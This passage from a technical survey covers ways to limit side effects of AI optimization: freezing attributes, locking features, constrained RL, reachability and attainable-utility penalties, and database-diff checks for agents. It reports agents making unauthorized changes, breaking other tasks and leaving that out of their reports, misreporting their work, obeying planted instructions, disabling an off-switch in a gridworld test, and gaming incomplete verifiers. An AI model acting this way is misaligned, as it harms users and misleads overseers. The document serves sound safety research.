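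Neth concludes that the theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that harm would follow if the floors were low enough, and in practice they may not be. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail badly under those functions too. Both objections are sound, but neither affects Theorem 1, because the pressure on unmentioned attributes exists whether or not reaching the floor would be catastrophic.

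### Freezing what the proxy leaves out

The remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Write s = (m, k), where m stands for the mentioned attributes and k for the others, and let k₀ be the starting values of the others. Define the proxy as

Ũ(m) = U(m, k₀)

By their Proposition 2, proxy utility equals true utility in any state the robot can reach without changing k. Because k = k₀ in such a state, U(s) = U(m, k) = U(m, k₀) = Ũ(m). The starting state also has k = k₀, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

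A recommender example adapted from their paper shows the size of the effect. True utility is the sum of four attributes, each at least 0, whose squares sum to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Proxy maximized freely | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
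| Proxy maximized, last two frozen | 2.78 | 2.78 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| True optimum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Without a freeze, the optimizer splits the whole budget of 100 evenly between the two mentioned attributes, so each reaches √50, or 7.07. With the freeze, diversity and well-being stay at 6.5 each and use 2 × 6.5² = 84.5 of the budget. The optimizer splits the remaining 15.5 evenly between the mentioned attributes, so each reaches √7.75, or 2.78. The proxy then rises from 2 to 5.57, and true utility rises by the same 3.57.

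The free optimizer raises true utility at first. If it keeps the two mentioned attributes equal to each other and draws equally on the other two, true utility climbs to 20, where all four attributes stand at 5. It then declines, but drops below its starting value only when diversity and well-being have fallen under about 0.44. Stopping at the right moment would therefore give higher true utility than the freeze. But the proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so it can't be used to identify that moment.

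Both premises of Proposition 2 are demanding. One is that the proxy must equal true utility when the other attributes are fixed, so the designer has to get the exchange rate between the mentioned attributes right. If the designer counts revenue three times as heavily as engagement, the recommender with the freeze in place ends at about (3.74, 1.24, 6.5, 6.5), with a true utility of 18.0. This is still an improvement from the original start, but it would be a loss if the platform had already been at (2.78, 2.78, 6.5, 6.5), even though diversity and well-being never moved. The exchange rate can also depend on the frozen attributes. If engagement is worth more when content is diverse, the designer can't set its weight without knowing how diverse the content is.

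The robot must also be able to hold the other attributes fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this a fundamentally difficult problem, since the set of attributes is presumably large and unknown. Freezing even hard-to-measure attributes, such as diversity and well-being, requires some way to detect changes in them. Detecting changes still involves measurement, but it is easier than scoring the attributes because the designer need not know what a unit of well-being is worth.

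The freeze also prevents good trades. Reaching the true optimum requires lowering diversity and well-being from 6.5 to 5, which the freeze forbids, so the robot can't gain the last 1.4 units of utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recover them by letting people change the proxy as the robot works. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses, which in this example is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. In each round, the proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot freezes the rest. By their Proposition 5, this procedure converges to the true optimum if U is concave and C is convex.

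In the example, the first round can trade diversity against revenue, which brings both to 5.33 and true utility to 18.2. The second trades well-being against engagement quality and raises true utility to 19.95. Two more rounds even out the remaining differences and bring it to 20. However, this requires the proxy to include diversity and well-being at different points, so the designers must be able to value all four attributes after all.

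### Naming every attribute is not enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that putting every attribute into the proxy, instead of freezing any, can also fail. They study "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute people care about, as true utility does, but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if expected true value ends at or below η as optimization power grows without limit, whatever the optimization method and initial probabilities of the states.

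Their theorem applies when the set of feasible attribute values is bounded. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy then exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. The condition is necessary because the proxy rises with every attribute, so its maximum must lie on the frontier. It is sufficient because, for any frontier state, Cross and colleagues construct a proxy that rises with every attribute and has its only maximum there.

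For the recommender, the worst frontier states have one attribute at 10 and the others at 0, with a true utility of 10. A proxy that values all four attributes can therefore lead to a worse result than the proxy that ignored two of them, which ended at 14.1. Even a simple weighted sum can do this. With a weight of 10 on revenue and 1 on each of the others, the optimizer ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), with a true utility of 12.8.

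The freeze covers only attributes that the proxy leaves out, so including an attribute with a small weight can make the result worse. Leaving out diversity and well-being and freezing them gives 18.6, while including them with a small weight removes the freeze and gives 12.8. An attribute that nobody can weigh properly may therefore be safer outside the proxy, if the ban on moving it can be enforced.

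Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with true values almost everywhere. In a world with finitely many states, none of which people consider perfect, a single wrongly valued state is enough to cause total failure. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and four settings. The agent values three settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. They also show that in a continuous world, a totally catastrophic proxy exists however small the permitted error and however rarely it may occur. The construction raises the proxy to its maximum in a tiny region around the worst state, so random testing will almost never find the error.

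These proofs show that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They suggest limiting how hard the agent optimizes, for instance by having it choose at random among the best few percent of actions. A hard state limit protects in a different way. At the junction, a ban on damaging trains removes the collision from the feasible set, so the value the proxy assigns to it no longer matters.

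### Features locked until a person says otherwise

To turn the freeze into an algorithm, one needs a model with actions and a rule for deciding what to freeze. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use a factored Markov decision process, in which a state consists of the values of separate features, such as the robot's location, the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet. They sort the features into three groups:

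- free features, which the robot may change;
- locked features, which it must never change;
- unknown features, about which nobody has told it anything.

The planner treats unknown features as locked. It solves the linear program from the previous section with the added constraint that the occupancy measure is zero for every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. If any policies satisfy this constraint, the program finds one that has the highest return among them.

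This is a constrained Markov decision process with a cap of zero. A positive cap, such as the 9% allowed for the ruined flower bed, can still permit damage that is confined to a few runs or comes late. A cap of zero rules out both. Costs can't be negative, so their average is zero only if the cost is zero at every step of every run that can occur.

Locking features by default can also protect things nobody thought of. An ordinary constrained process let the courtyard robot track mud indoors. The locking rule forbids this even if the designer doesn't know that the owners dislike mud, as long as the state description includes the cleanliness of the floor and nobody has declared that feature free. The rule doesn't protect values that depend on a free feature or on something missing from the state description. For example, it doesn't help owners who dislike having the robot parked in the doorway,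 because the robot's location must be free for the robot to do anything.

Locking everything whose status is unknown can make the robot slow or leave it with no route, so Zhang and colleagues let it ask the user questions. In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two others require moving a box and opening a door, and a longer one goes around the boxes but still needs the door. The status of a third box and a third door is also unknown, but asking about them would waste the user's time, because no sensible route touches them however the user answers the other questions.

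The planner finds the features worth asking about as follows:

1. Find the best policy when all unknown features are free, and note which of them it changes.
2. Lock some combination of the features noted so far, find the best policy again, and add any new features it changes.
3. Continue until no combination yields a new feature.

In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each relevant feature. The example has four relevant features and 16 combinations, but 11 repeat a case already solved, so the planner computes only five.

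The planner then asks a single question about up to k features, which it chooses by minimax regret. A question's maximum regret is the most return the planner could lose, across all possible sets of true permissions, by asking it instead of the best alternative question. The planner picks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose a courtyard robot can ask its owners about one feature. The safe corridor takes 60 seconds, a route over the flower bed takes 30, and a route through a closed gate takes 40. If the robot asks about the bed, the worst case is that the owners forbid it but would have allowed the gate, so the robot loses 20 seconds. If it asks about the gate, the worst case is that they forbid it but would have allowed the bed, so the robot loses 30. It therefore asks about the bed, where the worst-case loss is smaller. This choice ignores probabilities, so the robot would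 ask the same question even if owners almost always refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, each a separate unknown feature. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, other squares carried random penalties, and there was always one carpet-free path to the switch. Over 1,500 trials, the method always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret, and was much faster than an exhaustive search as k grew. A greedy heuristic did about as well for small k. The method's advantage over it was largest with ten relevant features and questions about four of them. When Zhang and colleagues assigned probabilities to the user's answers and measured expected regret instead, their method still beat the heuristic, except where permission was very likely or very unlikely.

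The robot changes only what it has permission to change, so a badly chosen question wastes the user's attention but doesn't make the result less safe. Safety does depend on the user's answers. If the user says "yes" to the door without thinking of the cat, the cat isn't protected.

The 2018 method starts from a policy known to be safe and looks for a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that has no such policy. They require the robot to reach its goal, since otherwise standing still would count as a solution. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it has permission for everything some route requires, or until it learns that every route contains a locked feature and can report that the task is impossible.

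The order of the questions affects how many the agent has to ask. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2, another changes features 1 and 3, and the chances of permission to change features 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 60% and 60%. If the agent pursues the route most likely to be permitted, and asks first about the feature on it most likely to be permitted, it needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 reduces the average to 1.7, because both routes change that feature and a refusal rules them both out.

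### A limit at every step

The linear program is impractical for robots with neural-network policies, so *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts the trust-region methods of the previous section. A "state-wise" constraint limits the expected cost of each step, whereas constrained policy optimization limits only the discounted total. The paper's examples are avoiding collisions and holding on to a glass until it is over a stable surface, two tasks in which a good average is of little use.

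A separate constraint for each step would be too expensive to handle, so Zhao and colleagues cap the expected maximum cost over a run instead. This is at least as strict, because no step's cost can exceed the maximum. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning works with sums, and a maximum isn't one. They get around this by adding to the state a record M of the highest cost so far, and charging only for increases:

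D = max( cost of this step − M, 0 )

If the costs of five steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the charges are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the maximum cost. The expected maximum is now an ordinary expected total, so the usual tools apply to it.

For the flower bed, where the cost is 1 if the bed is ruined and 0 otherwise, the expected maximum is the probability that the bed is ruined at some point during the run. Late damage therefore counts in full, so a robot that waits 500 steps before ruining the bed has an expected maximum of 1, however small its discounted cost. But once a robot has gone half a meter into a forbidden zone, going half a meter in again doesn't increase the maximum.

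Each update maximizes the predicted return within a trust region of size δ, subject to

M̄(πₖ) + predicted change + 2(H + 1) · ε · √(δ/2) ≤ w

where M̄(πₖ) is the current policy's expected maximum cost, H the length of a run, w the cap, and ε the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. The last term on the left is a worst-case allowance for prediction error. Because the constraint includes this allowance, unlike in constrained policy optimization, an exact update always respects the cap. With runs of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.02, as in the experiments, the allowance is about 200ε, which leaves room for improvement only if ε is very small. In practice the algorithm relies on the same approximations and recovery step as constrained policy optimization.

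Zhao and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or touching pillars. They set the cap to zero for every method that accepts one. The table gives the total cost per episode after training in three of the harder tasks, averaged over two training runs.

| Task | No limit | Cap on the discounted total | Cap on the maximum |
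|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.187 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Two-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.327 | 0.178 | 0.055 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.48 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

The method reduced reward by at most 3% in the first two tasks and about 7% in the third. It wasn't the best on every measure. With a flying robot and one hazard, a competing method that corrects each action before execution had a lower cost per episode. With a humanoid robot, the method took such long detours around hazards that its total cost exceeded that of several competing methods, although its cost per step was the lowest.

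No entry in the table is zero, despite the cap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation, so violations can still occur in use, and they recommend a separate safety monitor for critical applications. Their method makes a state limit stricter, but it still covers only costs that someone has defined.

### When the world moves by itself

All these methods work best if nothing changes unless the robot changes it. Zhang and colleagues assumed deterministic transitions in their example, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no chance events. If a frost could kill the courtyard's flowers with a probability of 0.0005 per step, whatever the robot does, the bed would be ruined 4.7% of the time even if the robot never moved. No policy could then keep the occupancy of ruined states at zero, so the linear program would have no solution.

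The baseline breaks the freeze even more often. With the frost added to its own crossings, the bed is ruined 12.9% of the time instead of 9.0%. A strict freeze would therefore forbid the policy that the designers consider acceptable.

Locking more features makes this worse. Suppose the state has 1,000 features, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing by itself at each step. After 100 steps, all of them still have their starting values in only 37% of runs. Locking every unknown feature protects things nobody thought of, but it is also the rule that random changes break soonest.

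For random transitions, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the zero with an upper bound on the occupancy of unsafe states. This makes the problem solvable again, but it brings back the weaknesses of a positive cap, and someone must choose the number. At 4.7%, the courtyard robot is never allowed to cross the bed, so the baseline remains forbidden. At 12.9%, the baseline is allowed, but in a season without frost the robot can cross 50% more often than the baseline and stay under the cap, because the cap covers total damage, whether by frost or by the robot.

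Counting only the changes that would not have happened without the robot would separate the two. This requires a model of how the world would have developed without the robot. Many side-effect penalties, which discourage change instead of forbidding it, rely on the same kind of model.

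## What changes when a ban on side effects becomes a penalty?

A ban on changing a variable applies no matter how much the change would increase the proxy reward. Under a penalty, the optimizer still makes the change whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues use two tasks to show why this can be useful. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes rules out the omelette, while a well-chosen penalty protects the vase and still lets the robot break the eggs.

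Much depends on the size of the penalty, as the recommender from the previous section shows. Its proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, and the freeze held content diversity and community well-being at 6.5 each. Suppose the designer instead subtracts β from the proxy for every unit either one moves.

| Price β | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
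| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 19.0 |
| 2.34 or more | 2.78 | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Any penalty weight between about 0.43 and 2.33 gives a better result than the freeze, because the optimizer can now make the trade that the freeze ruled out. A higher weight has the same effect as the freeze. With a weight below about 0.06, the platform ends up below its starting utility of 15. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of what diversity and well-being are worth, which the freeze did not require.

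This penalty still needs a list of protected variables. Researchers on side effects have mostly looked for penalties that work without one.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues penalize the agent for losing options. Their penalty takes three steps to compute.

The reachability of state y from state x measures how easily the agent could get from x to y if it tried:

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᵣᴺ

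where N is the number of steps the trip takes and γᵣ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. With γᵣ = 1, only the probability of ever arriving counts.

The penalty compares the actual state s with a reference state s′, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

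d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. The result is the average loss of reachability. Gains count as zero, so they can't offset losses. As before, the agent receives the task reward minus β · d at each step.

Take an open room of 5 × 5 squares and an agent that can push a box but not pull it. With 25 places for the box and 24 left for the agent, there are 600 states. The box starts against a wall, one square from a corner. The agent can slide it along the wall but can't get behind it to push it back into the room, so the box has five possible positions and 5 × 24 = 120 states are reachable. With γᵣ = 1, the two possible pushes compare as follows:

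| Push | States still reachable | Penalty d |
|---|---|---|
| Along the wall, away from the corner | 120 | 0 |
| Into the corner | 24 | 96/600 = 0.16 |

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 and that the corner route reaches the goal six steps after the box enters the corner, while the wall route takes two more steps. The penalties on the corner route total 6 × 0.16β = 0.96β. The agent therefore chooses the wall route once β exceeds about 2.1, and the designer doesn't have to specify that putting boxes in corners is bad.

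A simpler measure is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the reference state. Krakovna and colleagues call it unreachability and object that it ignores the size of the loss. Once the agent has broken one vase and can't return to the reference state, breaking ninety-nine more adds no penalty. In the room, if the box starts in the middle, leaving it against a wall puts 480 states out of reach, and leaving it in a corner puts 576. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.80 for the wall and 0.96 for the corner, while unreachability gives 1 for both.

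### Penalties that cause side effects

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of measure and reference state in three small gridworlds:

- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square without interfering.
- In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off.
- In Box, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner.

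The table covers the versions with γᵣ = 0.99.

| Measure | Reference state | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | pass | pass | fail |
| Unreachability | Inaction from the start | pass | fail | fail |
| Unreachability | Inaction for one step | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction from the start | pass | fail | pass |
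| Relative reachability | Inaction for one step | pass | pass | pass |

The starting state is a poor baseline in Sushi because the world changes by itself. Once the person has eaten the dish, every state that contains it is out of reach, and the agent is penalized for the loss. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt. Unreachability avoids this problem only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices.

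Comparing with inaction from the start removes this problem but causes another in Vase. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation and is penalized at every step, so the agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 avoids it, because lifting the vase is reversible and incurs no penalty.

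On a scale where 1 is ideal behavior, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. The penalized agents' failures in those two environments are harms that the penalty introduced. The unpenalized agent scored 0 only in Box.

Stepwise inaction is the baseline that passes all three tests when combined with relative reachability. It is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so each change is penalized once, when the agent makes it. Delayed damage needs a correction, because if the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline state. The penalty must therefore compare simulated futures from the actual state and the baseline state, assuming the agent does nothing further in either.

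These results show each penalty at its best, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for every variant and kept the one that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Designers who had such a measure could put it in the reward. The method also compares all pairs of states, 360,000 even for the 600-state room, and the experiments used a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction.

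Stepwise inaction has its own weakness. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash. The robot therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one for every task.

### Low impact and attainable utility

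*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* addresses the choice of penalty weight by limiting what the AI can gain. The AI maximizes U = u − μR, where u is its goal, R is its impact and μ is the penalty weight. The goal u has an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach. If u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 100, no success at the task can make up for an R above 0.01. To define a world in which the AI was never turned on, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

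One of their definitions of R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any single combination of values of the monitored variables. With billions of variables, each combination may be so improbable that even a complete change in the likely futures hardly alters the probability of any one combination, a drawback they don't discuss. Total variation would reflect such a change because it adds up the differences across all combinations. The proposal is purely theoretical.

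Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, protects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could still earn on auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent receives

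R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets the price. Like a behavior limit, this compares an action with a default action in the same state. But it measures the difference by what the agent could achieve afterwards, so two different actions that leave the same options open cost nothing. It is therefore neither a pure state limit nor a pure behavior limit.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Their full method avoided the side effect in all five of their gridworlds. Relative reachability, with a baseline of inaction from the start, failed the off-switch test and a vase test. Turner and colleagues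 expect it would pass both if it used stepwise inaction and penalized gains, so the failures reflect those two choices more than the use of reachability. However, penalizing gains also discourages desirable changes.

The researchers used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, but found that five were enough in one of the gridworlds. They take this as a sign that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually does the same to many others. The penalty weight λ still matters. Reaching the goal ends the episode and any chance of achieving other goals, so the agent earns 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is above 1.

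### The test in SafeLife

Gridworlds like these have dozens of states, while SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. Cells on a large grid live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive, and a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then reported what appears to be the largest test of either method.

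Their agents earned reward for creating gray cells or removing red ones, and none for leaving green cells alone. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. Training proceeded as follows:

1. For 100,000 steps the agent moved at random, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
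2. For a million steps the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation.
3. For 3.9 million steps it trained on the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

Turner and colleagues compared it with the same learning algorithm under two other conditions: no penalty, and a simple penalty on the number of cells that differed from the start. For each task, they generally used four sets of eight environments, with five training runs per set.

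| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Simple distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

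The middle two columns are for attainable utility preservation. The simple distance protects green cells well as long as the world is static. The last task, where yellow cells keep appearing, repeats the Sushi problem on a larger scale. The agent is penalized for changes it did not cause and wanders without doing its job.

The results are encouraging for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but between a quarter and three quarters of the damage remained, even on levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels. Adding auxiliary rewards did not reliably help, and raising λ much further made the agent stop moving.

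### Checking databases before and after a task

Software agents, which are language models that operate other programs, mostly act on databases. A database is easy to copy before a task and compare with the result, so side effects can be checked directly. An early example is AppWorld, released by Trivedi and colleagues in 2024. According to *ProST* (2025), it simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo, with 101 database tables and 750 tasks. Its tests accept any way of doing a task, but they also check for collateral damage, meaning changes that the task did not call for.

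*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this idea strictly to 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The program lists every row that the agent added, deleted or modified, then checks whether the task requires each change or the change is to a field that can be ignored, such as a timestamp. If any other change remains, the task scores zero, however well the agent did the rest.

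This applies the locking rule from the previous section to grading. When developers train an agent on such scores, the rule becomes a penalty equal to the full reward for the task.

Without documentation for the services, the nine models passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used similar checks on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of single attempts but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks. Neither set of figures separates failures caused by unfinished work from those caused by unwanted changes.

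*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects separately from task success. For each of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, it specifies which changes the user has authorized. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of the unauthorized changes came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two messages fit the description. The models should have asked for clarification, but in 38.8% of these runs they acted without it. On the other tasks, they made unauthorized changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

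The rates are higher when a side effect is the easiest way to finish. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job that needed a resource already in use by another task, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. A separate program then checked whether the other task was still working. Across 17 models, agents finished their own job and broke the other one in 44.5% of runs. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent's final report left out both the conflict and what the agent had done about it. Every test case contained a conflict and the agents had the privileges to interfere, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

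*ClawsBench*, by Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), counts a broader set of harms, including leaking confidential data and obeying instructions planted in documents. Agents given full instructions and guidance took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of trials.

Telling an agent to be careful helps only partly. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, an instruction not to affect existing tasks reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which removing an explicit statement of scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Caution also lowers task performance here, as it does in the gridworlds. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, requiring confirmation before changes reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also reduced goal completion by 13 to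 17 percentage points.

### Harm by any route, if someone records it

The main argument for checking states is that the check doesn't depend on how the damage happened. An agent that writes its own code can delete a file with a standard command, through a program's interface or as a by-product of some script. A list of forbidden commands will miss some of these routes, but checking whether the file still exists covers all of them. Similarly, the health check in ClashBench detects that the other task has failed whether the agent stopped it, took its memory or canceled its booking. A state check also doesn't rely on the agent's report. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that reported turning off a user's automatic email reply but had stored the setting in the wrong form. Only the check of the final database revealed the error.

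The main objection is that the check covers only what someone records. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on older office software, makes this limit explicit by requiring no unexpected changes to "monitored" files, database rows or application state. The copies of services in Agent-Diff leave out notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant for evaluation. Yet unsolicited meeting invitations to outside partners are one of the traps in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. An agent can also reveal a secret in its answer without changing any database rows. Li and colleagues therefore also grade the final response in 30 of their 507 tasks, including whether it protects confidential information.

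Comparing two snapshots also misses whatever happens between them. If an agent gives a stranger access to a folder and withdraws it an hour later, the snapshots match, but the stranger may have copied everything. *Task Success Is Not Enough* addresses this by examining each change the agent makes. The check then depends on the agent's route again, because it covers only changes made through tools it can log.

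Incomplete tests can miss even recorded changes. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions to tasks in AppWorld and in WorkArena, a similar benchmark, and added unrequested changes. Some of the altered solutions still passed. The tests reliably confirmed the requested change but did not reliably rule out others. Abrich's company develops tools for checking automated work, so it has an interest in such findings, but the audit compared the stored data directly and the code is public. An agent trained with these tests as its reward would have no reason to avoid the extra changes they miss.

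The argument therefore holds for the part of the world that the database records, as long as the tests compare all of it. A strict rule such as Agent-Diff's closes the gaps that Abrich found, but it can't check variables that the database doesn't record.

Strict rules also depend on the sandbox. Comparing a database before and after a task uses the starting state as the baseline, which failed in Sushi. It works in these benchmarks because each agent works alone in a private copy. In a real company, colleagues edit the same calendars and files while the agent runs, and the comparison would count their changes as the agent's. A log of who changed what would make it possible to separate the two.

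## What does each kind of limit guarantee about a value nobody wrote down?

Experiments can test a limit only against harms that someone thought to measure. For a value that nobody wrote down, a designer has to rely on proofs that bound the loss without specifying the value. Six such bounds follow, all stated in normalized returns. V is the omitted value, a function of states and actions with values between 0 and 1 unless the text gives another range. The baseline policy π_b has occupancy measure μ_b, and the new policy π has occupancy measure μ. The loss is J(π_b, V) − J(π, V).

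In the courtyard test case, the new robot crosses the flower bed with probability 0.01 per step, compared with 0.001 for the baseline. The resulting true loss on the flowers is 0.407.

### The distance between occupancy measures

Because a return is an average under the occupancy measure, the loss is

J(π_b, V) − J(π, V) = Σ ( μ_b(s, a) − μ(s, a) ) V(s, a)

Nobody knows V, so we look for the V that makes this sum largest. It equals 1 wherever the baseline spends more time than the new policy and 0 everywhere else. The sum then adds up all the time that the new policy has taken away from the baseline's pairs, which is exactly the total variation. Hence

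loss ≤ TV(μ, μ_b)

for every V with range 1. For a value with range B, the bound is B times as large. No smaller number would work for all omitted values, because the worst V reaches the bound.

Achiam and colleagues use the same step, a case of Hölder's inequality, to bound the change in a known reward. Their argument doesn't depend on the reward being known, so it also applies to values that nobody has specified.

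For the two crossing robots, the total variation is 0.407 if we record only the condition of the bed, and 0.412 if we also record whether the robot is crossing. The second figure is the loss on the worst possible value, which is 1 when the robot keeps to the corridor beside an intact bed and 0 otherwise. The loss on the flowers is therefore close to the worst case.

The state description still has to include whatever matters. If it covers only one courtyard, a small total variation does not protect owners who care about the chance that two neighboring courtyards lose their flowers in the same week.

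### From differences in action to differences in state

Designers usually limit the difference between action probabilities, which is easier to compute than an occupancy measure. A lemma by Achiam and colleagues connects the two.

Let d_b and d be the state occupancies of the two policies, and let T and T′ be the matrices of state-to-state transition probabilities when the agent follows the baseline and the new policy. The flow condition from the linear program gives

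d_b = (1 − γ) ρ + γ T d_b and d = (1 − γ) ρ + γ T′ d

Subtracting the first from the second and solving for the difference gives

d − d_b = γ · ( Δ + γ T′Δ + γ² T′²Δ + … ), where Δ = (T′ − T) d_b

Δ is the shift that results when the new policy takes over for a single step in the states the baseline visits. An action has the same consequences whichever policy chose it, so this shift can't exceed the average difference between the action probabilities. The remaining terms follow the shift through later steps. A further step under the same policy can't make two distributions more different, so each term is at most γ times the one before, and the series adds up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times its first term. The result is

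TV(d, d_b) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · average of TV( π(·|s), π_b(·|s) ) over the baseline's visits

The average is over states that the baseline visits, so a designer can estimate it before running the new policy. If V also depends on actions, the average action difference is added once more, which raises the factor from γ/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ).

In the courtyard the action difference is 0.009 in every state and the factor is 99, so the bound is 0.891, more than twice the true loss. There are two reasons for the gap. Once the bed is ruined, crossing it changes nothing, so the action difference matters only during the 91.0% of the time that the baseline's bed is intact. Leaving out the rest reduces the bound to 0.811. The other reason is that the lemma treats every shift as permanent. A bed that the new robot spares at one step may fall to the same robot later, so the shift shrinks by a factor of 0.99 ×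 0.99 at each step, once for the discount and once for the new robot's 1% chance of crossing. The exact sum is

0.99 × 0.009 × 0.910 / (1 − 0.99²) = 0.407

which is the true loss.

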